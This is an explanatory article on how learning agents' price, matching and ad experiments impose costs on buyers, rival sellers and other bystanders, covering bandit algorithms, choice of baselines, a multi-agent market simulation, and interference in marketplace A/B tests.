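# Exploration costs that learning AI agents impose on others in shared markets

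## How learning agents explore a market and how the cost reaches others

A learning agent in a market is a program that sets prices, places bids or decides which products or workers a customer sees, and that adjusts its choices based on the results of earlier ones. Past records may help a little in predicting how buyers will respond to a price that nobody has charged before, but mostly the agent has to charge the price and see what happens. Such a trial may leave the buyer worse off, along with people who had no part in the transaction. The external cost of exploration is the loss that an agent's trials cause to anyone other than the agent and its owner, measured against a stated baseline.

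A price test at ZipRecruiter, an online service that helps employers find job applicants, illustrates who can gain and lose when a seller experiments with prices. In August and September 2015, 7,867 businesses reached the company's payment page, and each was randomly shown one of ten monthly prices from $19 to $399. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, report that 24% subscribed at the standard price of $99 and 11% at $399. A business that subscribed at $19 paid $80 a month less than the standard price. One that was shown $399 either paid $300 more or went without a service it might have bought for $99. The company benefited, since $399 brought in about $44 per prospective customer, compared with $24 at the standard price. A month later it raised its price to $249 and kept it there until at least May 2021, so the test also affected later customers.

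People planned that test and then ended it. A pricing agent can run similar trials all the time, on every product, without anyone approving each price. Who pays for these trials, how much do they pay, and what limits on an agent's exploration does the harm justify?

### The bandit problem and three ways to solve it

Computer scientists study this kind of trial and error as the bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with different, unknown payouts and must decide which arm to pull next. *Multi-Armed Sampling Problem and the End of Exploration* (2025) traces the problem to work by Robbins in 1952, and *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012) credits Rothschild with applying it to pricing in 1974. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, in which a learner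 has a fixed set of options ("arms") and a number of rounds. In each round, it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. A seller who charges a shopper $15, for example, doesn't see what the same shopper would have done at $10 or $20.

A learner exploits when it chooses the arm that looks best on the evidence so far, and explores when it chooses an arm that currently looks worse, partly to learn its result. *A survey on multi-player bandits* (2022) points out that a learner that only exploits may never try the best arm again after one unlucky result makes it look bad.

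The usual measure of performance is regret, the gap between what the learner could have earned and what it did earn:

    regret after T rounds = T × (average reward of the best arm)
                            − (sum of the average rewards of the arms chosen)

Suppose 1,000 shoppers will come to a seller whose app costs nothing to copy, and the seller can charge each of them $10 or $15. Half of all shoppers would buy at $10 and 30% at $15, but the seller doesn't know this. The lower price earns an average of $5.00 per shopper and the higher one $4.50, so each shopper who sees $15 adds 50 cents to the seller's regret.

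Under explore-then-commit, the agent shows each price to a set number of shoppers, compares the averages and keeps the price that did better for everyone else. With 100 shoppers per price, the trial phase produces $50 of regret. If the agent then commits to $10, regret stays at $50. But purchases are noisy, and after so short a trial the $15 price will look better in more than one run in four. The agent then shows $15 to the other 800 shoppers too, and total regret rises to $450.

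An epsilon-greedy agent mixes trials with its normal pricing instead of running them in a separate phase. For each shopper, it might pick a price at random with 10% probability and otherwise charge the price with the better average so far. Half of the random picks are $15, the worse price, so even an agent that ranks the prices correctly shows $15 to about 50 of the 1,000 shoppers, for $25 of regret. The trials never stop if the share of random picks is fixed, but Slivkins analyses a version in which the share shrinks over time.

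The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) scores each price by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and charges the price with the higher score rather than picking one at random. In Slivkins's version, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the bonus is √(2 ln T / n), where T is the total number of shoppers and n is the number of times the agent has tried that price. Suppose T is 1,000 and the agent takes over records of the first 200 shoppers from an older system: 160 saw $10 and spent $5.00 on average, and 40 saw $15 and spent $4.50. In dollars, the bonuses are $4.41 for the low price and $8.82 for the high one, which bring the scores to $9.41 and $13.32, so the next shopper sees $15. If the averages hold, roughly 90 shoppers in a row see $15 before its bonus shrinks enough for the two scores to meet.

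At this scale UCB is expensive. Starting from nothing, it would show $15 to about 400 of the 1,000 shoppers. It does better in long runs, as the same example shows with a million shoppers:

| Rule | Shoppers who see $15 | Seller's regret | When the trials happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit, 24,000 shoppers per price | 24,000 | $12,000 | All at the start |
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed 10% share | 50,000 | $25,000 | At a steady rate, without end |
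| UCB | about 18,500 | about $9,250 | Mostly early, then more and more rarely |

These figures assume that the observed averages are close to the true ones. The 24,000 comes from Slivkins's formula for the length of the trial phase. The general worst-case bounds on regret show the same pattern. With a hundred times as many shoppers, the bound rises about 22-fold for explore-then-commit and about tenfold for UCB, ignoring logarithmic terms.

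### Three kinds of market

A matching platform pairs participants who each care whom they get, such as clients and freelancers or patients and clinics, so price alone does not determine the matches. Economists look for a stable matching, in which no two participants would both prefer each other to their current partners. This assumes that participants know their own preferences. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) drops that assumption for one side of the market, whose members learn their preferences only through the matches they get. If two clients want to try the same freelancer for the same week, only one can get the match and learn from it.

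Online advertising platforms sell ad space by auction, often running one each time a page loads. The platform typically ranks ads by the bid and by its estimate of how likely a user is to click. A new ad has no click record, so the platform has to show it now and then ahead of ads that look better, to learn how often users click on it. Bidding makes this more than a bandit problem. Using data from an advertising platform in Asia, *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) finds that the amount of exploration that maximises the platform's revenue is substantially larger than an analysis of the bandit problem alone would suggest.

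Most shops use posted prices, where the seller sets a price and the buyer either accepts it or doesn't buy. Each possible price is an arm. *Nonparametric Pricing Bandits Leveraging Informational Externalities to Learn the Demand Curve* models a seller with no competitors, whose reward from a shopper is the price minus the cost if the shopper buys and zero otherwise. Real sellers usually have competitors, who may also be running pricing agents.

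### Four routes from a trial to other people

A learning agent's trial can give the person involved a worse deal, take a scarce match, slot or sale away from someone else, or feed misleading data to other learners. What the agent learns can also benefit people who come to the market later. All four effects occur on a platform that has to match existing buyers with untested sellers.

A plumber who has just joined a home-repair platform has no reviews and will get none until a customer risks a flooded kitchen by hiring them. *The importance of exploration in online marketplaces* describes the problem this creates for the platform, which learns about newcomers by exposing its existing buyers, who are its most valuable users, to unvetted sellers. In the paper's model, pure exploration gives the best rate of successful matches in many settings. Some buyers can still end up with a bad plumber even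 when the policy is good for buyers as a group.

Exploration by buyers' agents can also burden sellers. A buyer's agent might request quotes from ten plumbers to find out what a job should cost, with no real intention of replacing the buyer's current plumber. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks* (2025) models buyers like this, who inspect alternatives mainly to learn how much they value what they already have. Sellers put work into these inspections without a matching chance of a sale, and when their time is scarce, customers who do want to switch have to wait.

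Displacement is easier to quantify. *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (Baek, Dinev and Lykouris, 2026) studies a platform with a limited number of display slots. Each product has an attraction weight, and the chance that a customer picks it is its weight divided by the total weight of all the options, including buying nothing. For example, a page might have room for two plumbers, where plumber A has weight 1, plumber B has 0.8, a newcomer has 0.2, and hiring no one has 1. With A and B on the page, 36% of visitors hire A and 29% hire B. If the newcomer takes B's slot, A's share rises to 45%, the newcomer gets 9%, and B gets nothing. It takes eleven visitors on average for the newcomer to be hired once, and over those eleven visitors the platform loses about 1.1 jobs while B loses about 3.1.

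B is a bystander here, a participant who is affected by the trial but is not its subject. The platform has good reason to let the burden fall on B. Baek and colleagues prove that with one newcomer, and equal revenue from every product, the platform does best by filling the remaining slots with its most attractive established products. The weakest product on the page therefore loses its slot every time. Showing the newcomer alone would shorten the trial to about six visitors and cut B's loss to 1.7 jobs, but A would lose 2.1 and the platform 2.9. Filling the page keeps losses lower for the platform, and for A and B combined, but B loses nearly twice as many jobs as it would if the newcomer were shown alone. A badly chosen learning rule can make things worse for everyone. Baek and colleagues find that with several newcomers, UCB features too many of them at once, so established sellers give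 up more slots than even the platform's own interest requires.

Now suppose B uses a pricing agent. When the platform's experiment takes jobs away from B, the agent can't see the cause and may wrongly conclude that B's price is too high. The same kind of error happens when competing sellers test prices at the same time. Say that a $1 rise in a firm's own price loses it two sales a day, and a $1 rise in its rival's price brings it one. If the rival's price tends to go up 50 cents whenever the firm's goes up a dollar, the firm will see a loss of only 1.5 sales and underestimate how sensitive its customers are to price. *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020) works through this bias for two firms that each alternate between a high and a low price.

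This can happen even if the firms don't coordinate their tests. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026), firms explore independently but leave their rivals' prices out of their estimates of demand. Their prices can later start to move together, which distorts the estimates as just described and leads the firms to settle on supracompetitive prices, meaning prices above the level that one-off competition between them would produce. Buyers who never took part in any test pay those prices. Watching competitors more closely only partly solves the problem because, as *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing* (2026) notes, a seller may not know whether a rival's new price is an experiment or routine. Better remedies are among the methods for learning from fewer live trials.

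Exploration can also benefit later participants. Once one customer has hired the new plumber and left a review, everyone after that can choose with more knowledge. *Platforms and the Exploration of New Products* treats this as an externality between present and future buyers that could lead to too little exploration. Left to themselves, people tend to let others go first. According to *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), self-interested agents favour exploitation and may all converge on an inferior option. Simchowitz and Slivkins (2021), in *Exploration and Incentives in Reinforcement Learning*, apply the point to automated bidders and pricing agents, many of which act for small participants who trade too rarely to have much reason to explore. Limiting exploration therefore also harms people, including good newcomers who never get a first customer. Still, the benefit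 depends on who holds the information and what they do with it. A review helps the next buyer, whereas ZipRecruiter's test helped the company find a higher price.

### What ordinary regret leaves out

One of the original uses of the bandit problem was designing medical trials that would yield useful data with as little harm to patients as possible. In these trials, the reward is the patient's health outcome, so regret measures the total loss to the people the learner experiments on. Pricing research uses the same formula but makes the seller's revenue the reward. *Dynamic Online Pricing with Incomplete Information Using Multiarmed Bandit Experiments* warns that price experiments show many customers "suboptimal prices", but the cost it refers to is the seller's lost opportunity.

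In the app example, showing a shopper $15 instead of $10 costs the seller 50 cents on average. Three in ten shoppers buy anyway and pay $5 more, an average loss of $1.50 per shopper shown the higher price. Another two in ten would have bought at $10 but don't buy at $15. If the most they would have paid is spread evenly between $10 and $15, this adds 50 cents to the average loss. The average shopper shown $15 is therefore $2.00 worse off, four times the seller's regret, and the seller records the extra money from those who still buy as a gain.

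In this example, a better learning rule helps both the seller and the shoppers, because $15 is the wrong price for the seller too. But if 40% of shoppers would buy at $15, that price earns $6.00 per shopper and becomes the best arm. Showing $15 then adds nothing to regret, while showing $10 adds a dollar each time. An agent that learns faster will have lower regret, but it will also move shoppers to the higher price sooner. Whether that lasting increase counts as a cost of exploration depends on the baseline, which has to be chosen before any costs are counted.

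The platform's regret likewise excludes Plumber B's 3.1 lost jobs and includes only the 1.1 jobs the platform itself lost. Losses from misleading data are even harder to see because they appear in another firm's results, where they look like weak demand. They also make that firm's own calculations less reliable, since the basic bandit model assumes that an arm's average reward stays constant. Of the four routes, ordinary regret captures only the benefit of what the learner finds out, and only the part the learner receives as revenue.

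The mathematics does not require this choice of reward. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) models an agent whose actions also affect the income of a second party, such as an insurer dealing with a client, and measures regret in terms of their joint welfare. The second party first learns which payments change the agent's behaviour, then uses them to steer it. Under certain conditions on how the agent learns, the average shortfall in joint welfare shrinks towards zero over time. A shopper looking at a $15 price tag cannot use this method, because they can neither watch the agent nor afford to pay it.

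## Deciding what counts as a cost to others

An operator can work out who loses from a trial by drawing up a ledger with one line for each party, showing how much better or worse off the trial leaves them than a stated baseline. Suppose a shop buys a product for $4 and normally sells it for $5. Of every 1,000 shoppers, 950 buy at that price, so the shop makes $950. Its pricing agent tries $5.50 on one group of 1,000 shoppers, of whom 900 buy, and $4.50 on another group of 1,000, of whom 980 buy.

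| Change against the usual $5.00 | Trial at $5.50 | Trial at $4.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop's profit | +$400 (to $1,350) | −$460 (to $490) |
| Shoppers who buy at either price | −$450.00 | +$475.00 |
| Shoppers who buy only at the lower price | −$12.50 | +$7.50 |
| All shoppers | −$462.50 | +$482.50 |
| Shop and shoppers together | −$62.50 | +$22.50 |

The third line assumes that the most these shoppers would pay is, on average, halfway between the two prices. This assumption has little effect on the result, because none of the 50 who drop out would have gained more than 50 cents by buying at $5.00. Whatever the true average is, the $5.50 trial costs shoppers between $450 and $475.

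The $5.50 trial raises the shop's profit but leaves shoppers worse off, while the $4.50 trial lowers profit and leaves them better off. An agent that looks only at profit therefore records the harmful trial as a success and the helpful one as an expensive mistake. A cap on the profit an agent may lose to trials would stop the $4.50 trial and let the $5.50 trial run.

The shop can estimate shoppers' losses from its own prices and sales, but not its rivals' losses. If the 30 extra buyers at $4.50 would otherwise have bought nothing, no competitor loses anything. If all 30 would have bought from a rival that makes $1 per sale, the rival loses $30, and the overall result changes from a gain of $22.50 to a loss of $7.50. The shop can't distinguish these cases from its sales data because it makes 980 sales in both. Losing customers to a cheaper competitor is part of ordinary business, so the operator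 may decide that the rival's loss is no reason to stop exploring, but the record of costs to others should still include it.

Other lines depend on what the agent does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an agent that orders supplies, and lists effects on the vendor, a rival, the manufacturer and, if the goods are safety-critical, the workers who use them. None of them agreed to let the agent act. The paper also points out that an agent that misreads a page repeats the error until someone corrects the page or stops the agent, whereas a clerk would make one bad order. The total cost is therefore each loss multiplied by the number of trials that can happen before anyone checks. At 1,000 shoppers an hour, a weekend at $5.50 costs shoppers about $22,000.

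Gains and losses need to be counted separately, even within one group. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but the second treatment kills 10% of all patients who would have lived without it. Richens and colleagues therefore measure harm and benefit separately, and let the decision-maker give harm extra weight. In the shop, suppose the agent shows $5.50 to 500 shoppers and $4.50 to another 500. Shoppers as a whole gain $10, because those shown the higher price lose $231.25 and those shown the lower price gain $241.25. Counting losses just 5% more heavily than gains would make the total negative.

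### Three baselines

The first table compares each trial with the current policy, under which the shop keeps charging $5.00. The operator could instead compare each trial with the best policy in hindsight, as regret does, or with what would happen without the agent.

| Baseline | Shoppers in the $5.50 trial | Shoppers in the $4.50 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Present policy ($5.00) | −$462.50 | +$482.50 |
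| Best of the three prices for the shop ($5.50) | $0 | +$945 |
| Best of the three for shop and shoppers together ($4.50) | −$945 | $0 |
| Agent absent and product not on sale | A gain of unknown size | A gain of at least $945 |

A "best in hindsight" baseline must specify who the outcome is best for. Ordinary regret uses what is best for the shop, so it records zero for shoppers who see $5.50. If the baseline is instead what would happen without the agent, the result depends on what would replace it. If the shop could not sell the product at all without the agent, every purchase counts as a gain and a trial at almost any price looks harmless. This baseline suits the decision whether to use an agent at all, but it is a poor test of a single trial.

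AI safety researchers face the same choice when they design penalties for an agent's side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that each simple baseline can create bad incentives. If the baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, the agent may interfere with changes it did not cause, such as by taking a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. In the shop, if the baseline were frozen at $5.00, the agent would be blamed for a price rise that any seller would make after the wholesale cost went up to $5.20. "Present policy" should therefore mean the shop's existing pricing rule applied to current conditions.

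Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, but then the effects of earlier actions become part of the baseline. If the agent raises the price from $5.00 to $5.50 in ten daily steps of 5 cents, the ledger for the tenth day shows a loss of only about $45 per 1,000 shoppers, although they are $462.50 worse off than before the first step. Doing nothing may also be dangerous, as when a pharmacy's ordering agent lets the shelves run empty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes this danger in baselines built on inaction.

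The present policy is usually the best of the three for judging a trial, provided the operator fixes it before the agent starts learning. Richens and colleagues similarly would judge a negligent medical decision against standard clinical practice. The present policy also helps separate harm from a missed benefit. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) counts an outcome as harmful only if it is worse than the alternative and below a default level. With $5.00 as the default, a shopper who pays $5.00 while someone else gets the $4.50 trial price has missed a bargain but has not been harmed.

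This baseline leaves out existing harm. If competing agents have already pushed the price up to $5.00, charging that price for another year counts as no cost. Lasting changes also need to be counted separately. If the shop adopts $5.50 after the trial, the next 9,000 shoppers lose about $4,160, nine times the cost of the trial.

### When one group's presence harms another

A learner that serves several groups can also be judged by how each group would fare if the others were absent. Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues (2018), in *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, call the part of the regret that falls on a minority of users the minority regret. Their measure of group externality is

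    group externality = minority regret when the algorithm serves the minority alone
                        − minority regret when it serves everyone

A negative value means that the majority's presence makes the minority worse off. In the model, a single set of unknown weights determines how good each option is for every user, so one policy is best for everybody. Any harm therefore comes from the learning process, not from conflicting tastes.

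Their example is an app that directs drivers to a destination over one of two bridges, whose travel times are unknown. The majority, 95% of users, can reach only the top bridge. Most of the minority can reach only the bottom one, but 5% of the minority, or one user in 400 overall, can take either. The app uses LinUCB, a version of UCB for options described by a list of features. When it serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data on the top bridge, so its bonus for uncertainty favours the bottom one, and it sends drivers who have a choice over the bottom bridge. When it serves only the minority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and sends those drivers over the top bridge.

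If the top bridge is better, the minority's regret stays below a constant when the app serves only them, but grows at least in proportion to √T, where T is the total number of users, when the app also serves the majority. If the bottom bridge is better, the results swap, and the majority's presence helps the minority.

No algorithm can always achieve the better of the two results. Raghavan and colleagues set the difference between the bridges at 1/√T, which is so small that an algorithm would need on the order of T observations to detect it reliably, and by then it has served everyone. Any algorithm will therefore often send drivers the wrong way in at least one of the two cases, and if the cases are equally likely, its expected minority regret is of order √T. An algorithm that always matched the better result would have constant regret in both cases, which is impossible.

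The result is about how fast the loss grows, and the loss itself can be small. With a million users, about 2,500 have a choice of bridge, and each wrong choice loses 0.001 on a scale where the better bridge is worth 0.5, so the total loss is at most 2.5. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, call the example "somewhat pathological" because the gap between the bridges depends on a fixed number of users. They find that negative externalities disappear if the gap stays the same while the number of users grows without limit. This is more reassuring for a long-lived service with a stable product than for one whose options change every season. Raghavan and colleagues also show that when users differ enough, an algorithm that only exploits nearly removes the problem.

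### When exploration is excessive

A trial that costs other people something may still be worth doing. *Exploration Is Not What It Seeks*, the 2025 paper on buyers who inspect alternatives to learn about what they already have, gives a condition for when it is. The paper calls this motive catalytic exploration. In slightly simplified notation, the private and social rules are

    the buyer explores if      δ(V_switch + V_catalytic) ≥ c
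    society gains if           δ(V_switch + V_catalytic) − c > δ(E − S)

V_switch is the value of possibly finding a better option, V_catalytic is the value of learning how good the current choice is, and c is the buyer's own cost. E is the uncompensated cost to the party being inspected, S is the value of the information others gain, and δ discounts future amounts. Exploration is excessive when the buyer's net gain is positive but smaller than the net cost to everyone else.

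Suppose a customer's agent could ask a plumber for a quote. The quote is worth $12 to the customer, mostly as a check on their current plumber, and asking for it costs $1. Preparing it takes $20 of the plumber's time, and other customers learn something worth $3. Ignoring discounting, the customer gains $11 and everyone else loses $17, so an agent that counts only the customer's gain asks for the quote even though it does more harm than good. If the quote took only $10 of the plumber's time, the others' net loss would be $7 and the request would be worthwhile. A buyer may also skip a trial that would have helped people overall when S, the benefit to others, is larger than E, the cost to them.

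Cheaper exploration can make the problem worse. If asking for a quote took $15 of the customer's own time, they would not ask, and the plumber would not have to prepare one. An agent that cuts the cost to $1 makes asking worthwhile for the customer without reducing the plumber's work. The paper proves that better information technology can lower total welfare in this way, but it does not measure E or S in a real market.

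### Discoveries that others can use

The size of S depends on who can see the results. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) compares a learner that explores on its own with one that watches it. Under standard learning rules, the first learner's regret grows with the logarithm of time, while the second can keep its regret below a constant. In the basic bandit problem, the second learner can do this by seeing only the first learner's choices, without the rewards. In online advertising, paid services already track where competitors place their ads.

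*Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) finds that the temptation to let others explore first depends on what the players can see. In the model, two players take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one that may never pay off. When both see all the results, they give up on the risky option too early. When they see each other's choices but not the results, each has a reason to keep trying, because continuing suggests that the risky option has paid off and encourages the other to experiment as well. In equilibria where players don't randomise, they run between one and two times the socially optimal number of experiments if neither succeeds. Rival sellers often face a similar situation, since they can see each other's prices but not each other's sales. However, the model has no customers, so its "social optimum" covers only the two players.

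Some of the best field evidence comes from oil drilling, where firms can learn about their own chances from a neighbour's well. *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) finds in a theoretical analysis that firms tend to drill too much where they expect a large pool of oil and too little where they don't. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (Hodgson, 2024) fits a model to drilling off the British coast from 1964 to 1990 and estimates that a firm saw the results of a rival's well 64% of the time. In simulations, removing the incentive to wait for rivals brings exploration forward by about a year and a half and raises the industry's surplus by 52%. Letting firms see all results, while holding that incentive fixed, raises surplus by 24%. British rules kept well data confidential for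 about five years, and Hodgson finds that immediate publication would have raised surplus by 28%.

Sharing can also lead people to duplicate each other's work. In *To Stand on the Shoulders of Giants* (Lampert, Meir and Teodorescu, 2025), groups of four people searched a map for treasures that lay in clusters of three. Some groups had protection, meaning that whoever found the first treasure had the sole right to search around it. In the other groups, anyone could search there. When there was no find to search around, people with protection searched 60% of the time and those without it 53%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After a first find, the rates were 78% with protection and 90% without. But groups without protection needed 8.4 searches per treasure, compared with 7 for groups with it, partly because several people searched the same place.

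These percentages do not apply to pricing, where a seller may use what it learns to charge more, as ZipRecruiter did. A private price test gives shoppers no information they can use, so S is close to zero for them.

### Measuring the effect of replacing one agent

In a simulated market, researchers can directly measure how one agent affects its rivals' results by running the market again with that agent replaced. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with eight companies that compete for the same customers over 500 simulated days. A language model runs each company. It sets prices, stock levels, and marketing and research budgets, and can revise its decisions every seven days. Each company starts with $500,000 in cash, and its result is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with.

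Yan and colleagues first run the market with all eight models, then replace one with a fixed set of operating rules. The replacement runs the same company under the same random conditions, and the other seven models can adapt to it. The difference in each rival's result is the effect of the replaced model on that rival. They repeat this for every model under three sets of random conditions, for 27 runs in all. The averages for four of the eight models, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, are:

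| Model, compared with the fixed rules | Own company | Seven rivals together | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +$116,000 | +$350,000 | +$467,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +$132,000 | −$221,000 | −$90,000 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | +$23,000 | +$134,000 | +$157,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −$55,000 | −$518,000 | −$573,000 |

Sol and Astra, both from OpenAI, do better for their own companies than the fixed rules do, and by similar amounts, but Sol leaves rivals worse off while Astra leaves them better off. An owner who looked only at their own accounts would slightly prefer Sol.

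The effects on individual rivals are much less certain. Across five comparisons, Astra's effect on Sol ranged from a loss of $82,000 to a gain of $180,000. Of the 56 effects of one model on another, only four had an average larger than their standard deviation. One of the four was Sol's effect on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which lost between $39,000 and $340,000 in every comparison.

The measured effect on rivals also depends on the baseline. Under one set of random conditions, Yan and colleagues also replaced each model with a company that kept its opening policies. Astra left its rivals $170,000 better off than the fixed rules did, but $152,000 worse off than the unchanging company did. Changing the baseline reversed the sign of the effect for three of the eight models.

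In CEO Arena, Astra's rivals did better on average because they cut spending by more than they lost in revenue, but the simulation does not measure whether this left customers worse off. It also replaces the whole agent, so the differences reflect everything the model does, not just its exploration. To isolate the cost of exploration, researchers could replace an agent with a copy that only exploits.

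## Measuring spillovers from a live marketplace experiment

Researchers can run a simulated market like CEO Arena twice, once with an agent and once without it. The operator of a real market gets only one run, so the usual substitute is a randomised experiment, or A/B test. A random group of participants (the treated group) gets the new price, offer or algorithm, the rest (the untreated group) carry on as before, and the difference in results between the groups is the estimated effect. This works if no participant's result depends on what the others get, but in a market it usually does.

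Suppose a town has 100 hotel rooms that sell out every night. A booking site gives a random half of its guests an offer that doubles their booking rate. The treated guests take about 67 rooms and the untreated guests take 33, which looks like a gain of 34 bookings. The true gain is zero, because the town sells 100 rooms with or without the offer. Each half would have booked 50 rooms without the test, so the offer shifted about 17 bookings from untreated guests to treated guests.

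Interference is the effect of one participant's treatment on other participants' outcomes. In the hotel test, it makes the estimate wrong and leaves the untreated guests with 17 fewer rooms. That loss comes entirely from running the test and ends with it, since each half of the guests would go back to 50 rooms if the site gave everyone the offer.

The gap between the groups is a poor measure of how many rooms untreated guests lose. If 10% of guests get the offer, they take 18 rooms and the others take 82 instead of 90, a loss of 9%. If half the guests get it, the others lose 33%. In both tests a treated guest is exactly twice as likely to get a room as an untreated one, so comparing the groups doesn't reveal that the loss is larger in the second test.

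eBay had this problem when measuring the effect of marketing emails. Holtz and Aral (2020), in *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference*, cite a 2014 study by Blake and Coey in which a simple comparison exaggerated that effect. When someone who got the email wins an auction, the losing bidder may be in the untreated group, so one auction can add a purchase to the treated group and remove one from the untreated group. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, write that Blake and Coey's work suggests simple comparisons can overstate effects by up to 100%. Wang, in *The Design of A/B Tests in an Online Marketplace*, describes a similar problem when eBay tests price guidance for sellers.

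### Randomising buyers or sellers

The hotel test randomises buyers, but the site could instead attach the offer to a random half of the rooms. All 100 rooms would still sell, 50 in each group, so the estimate would correctly be zero.

Rooms are the scarce side of this market, and Johari and Murthy (2026), in *One-Sided Randomization in Two-Sided Platform Experiments*, argue that the scarce side is generally the one to randomise. The number of bookings can't exceed the number of participants on the scarce side, so randomising the larger side, as many practitioners prefer, gives a bigger sample but doesn't raise that limit. A test on 100,000 listings with 1,000 guests yields at most 1,000 bookings. Johari and Murthy prove that randomising the scarce side gives less bias in very unbalanced markets, with random error of no larger order, assuming that guests don't all want the same few listings.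 The proof is less useful when the two sides are about equal in size.

An accurate estimate of the total effect doesn't show who lost. In a buyer-side test, every seller deals with both treated and untreated buyers, so comparing the two groups of buyers can't show which sellers gained or lost business. For the same reason, a seller-side test can't show which buyers gained or lost. On the randomised side, the operator can measure the untreated group's losses by comparing its results during the test with those from before, as with the fall from 50 rooms to 33, but only if nothing else in the market changed in the meantime.

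Firms usually vary prices by product rather than by customer, so everyone sees the same price for the same item, although the grocery delivery service Instacart has shown shoppers different prices for the same item. In *Price Experimentation and Interference*, Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023) show that a price test's estimate of the effect on profit can have the wrong sign. Suppose a platform charges $100 for rooms that cost it $60 per booking, and every 100 rooms get 100 bookings a month. If it charged $110 for every room, bookings per 100 rooms would fall to 85 and monthly profit would rise from $4,000 to $4,250. When the platform tests this by raising the price of half the rooms, some guests who would have paid $110 take a $100 room instead. The $110 rooms then get 75 bookings per 100 rooms and the $100 rooms get 110. Profit per 100 rooms is $3,750 at the higher price and $4,400 at the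 lower one, so a profitable price rise looks like a loss of $650.

Johari and colleagues offer a correction that also measures the spillover. Bookings for the rooms that stayed at $100 rose by 10, from 100 to 110, because the other group's price went up. Adding twice that gain to the measured gap of −35 bookings gives the true effect, −15. The correction requires an equal split between the groups, a stable market and a price change small enough for demand to respond roughly linearly.

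It is uncertain how often tests favour the wrong price change. Johari and colleagues apply their conditions for this error to published estimates for economy Airbnb listings in Boston, where a booking costs the host $81.40 and a 1% price rise loses 2.33% of bookings. Nobody has measured how many of those bookings move to other listings. If a 1% price rise on half the listings gave the other half 2% more bookings, the conditions imply that a test would wrongly favour a price cut at any starting price between about $97 and $143. In their simulations, a firm that keeps following such tests ends up earning over 4% less profit than it could have, even in a balanced market.

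This mistake benefits shoppers because it keeps prices down. But when competing firms' prices move together, the error pushes prices above the competitive level.

### Randomising both sides

In a two-sided test, the platform randomises guests and listings separately, and the offer applies only when a treated guest looks at a treated listing. Chawla and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Double Diagonal Estimator*, analyse a model of such a market. Take a version with 1,000 listings, where 1,000 guests arrive in the time of an average stay and not booking appeals to them as much as all the listings put together. Without a test there are 382 bookings in that time, or 95.5 for each combination of half the guests with half the listings. If the offer doubles a listing's appeal and covers half of each side, the model gives these bookings:

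| | Treated listings | Untreated listings |
|---|---|---|
| Treated guests | 145.4 | 85.0 |
| Untreated guests | 85.0 | 99.5 |

Untreated guests book fewer of the treated listings because treated guests have already taken many of them. Overall, untreated guests make about 6 fewer bookings than they would without the test, and untreated listings receive about 6 fewer. Comparing the four cells therefore provides information about bystanders on both sides of the market, which no one-sided test does.

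Giving everyone the offer would add 118 bookings. The standard estimator scales up the top-left cell and subtracts the scaled-up total of the other three, which gives 222. The double diagonal estimator compares all bookings of treated listings with all bookings of untreated ones, which gives 92. Chawla and Syrgkanis prove that for small effects in a simple balanced market, their estimator underestimates the effect and the standard one overestimates it, so an operator could report both as a rough range. The double diagonal estimator had the smallest error in 35 of 40 simulated markets, and its median error was 20.5%, compared with 117.1% for the standard one. Chawla and Syrgkanis haven't tried it on a live platform.

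A two-sided test works only for changes that the platform can apply to particular pairs, such as a discount for one guest on one listing. The platform can't use it to test a new pricing tool for hosts, since a host who has the tool uses it for all guests.

Some platforms go further and split the market, so that treated buyers meet only treated sellers. The groups no longer compete, but everyone has less to choose from. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured the effect of this smaller selection on a short-video platform, in a test with no treatment. One group of viewers could see new posts from 70% of creators, and another group of the same size could see them from only 10%. The second group spent 12.3% less time on new posts and watched 19.0% fewer of them to the end. In a smaller cell, with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, viewing time fell by 29.8%. Effects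 on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because viewers turned to established content.

Creators were also worse off. In the cell with 10% of each side of the market, their new posts received 32.1% less viewing time than those of creators who could reach 70% of the audience, and they posted 2.4% less. In the 2% cell, viewing time was down 46.3% and posting was down 3.6%. An ordinary split test shrinks the market for both halves alike, so this loss largely cancels out of the comparison and an analyst could easily miss it.

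Shen and colleagues use a simple formula to plan such tests:

    share of engagement lost = 1 − p^(1/α)

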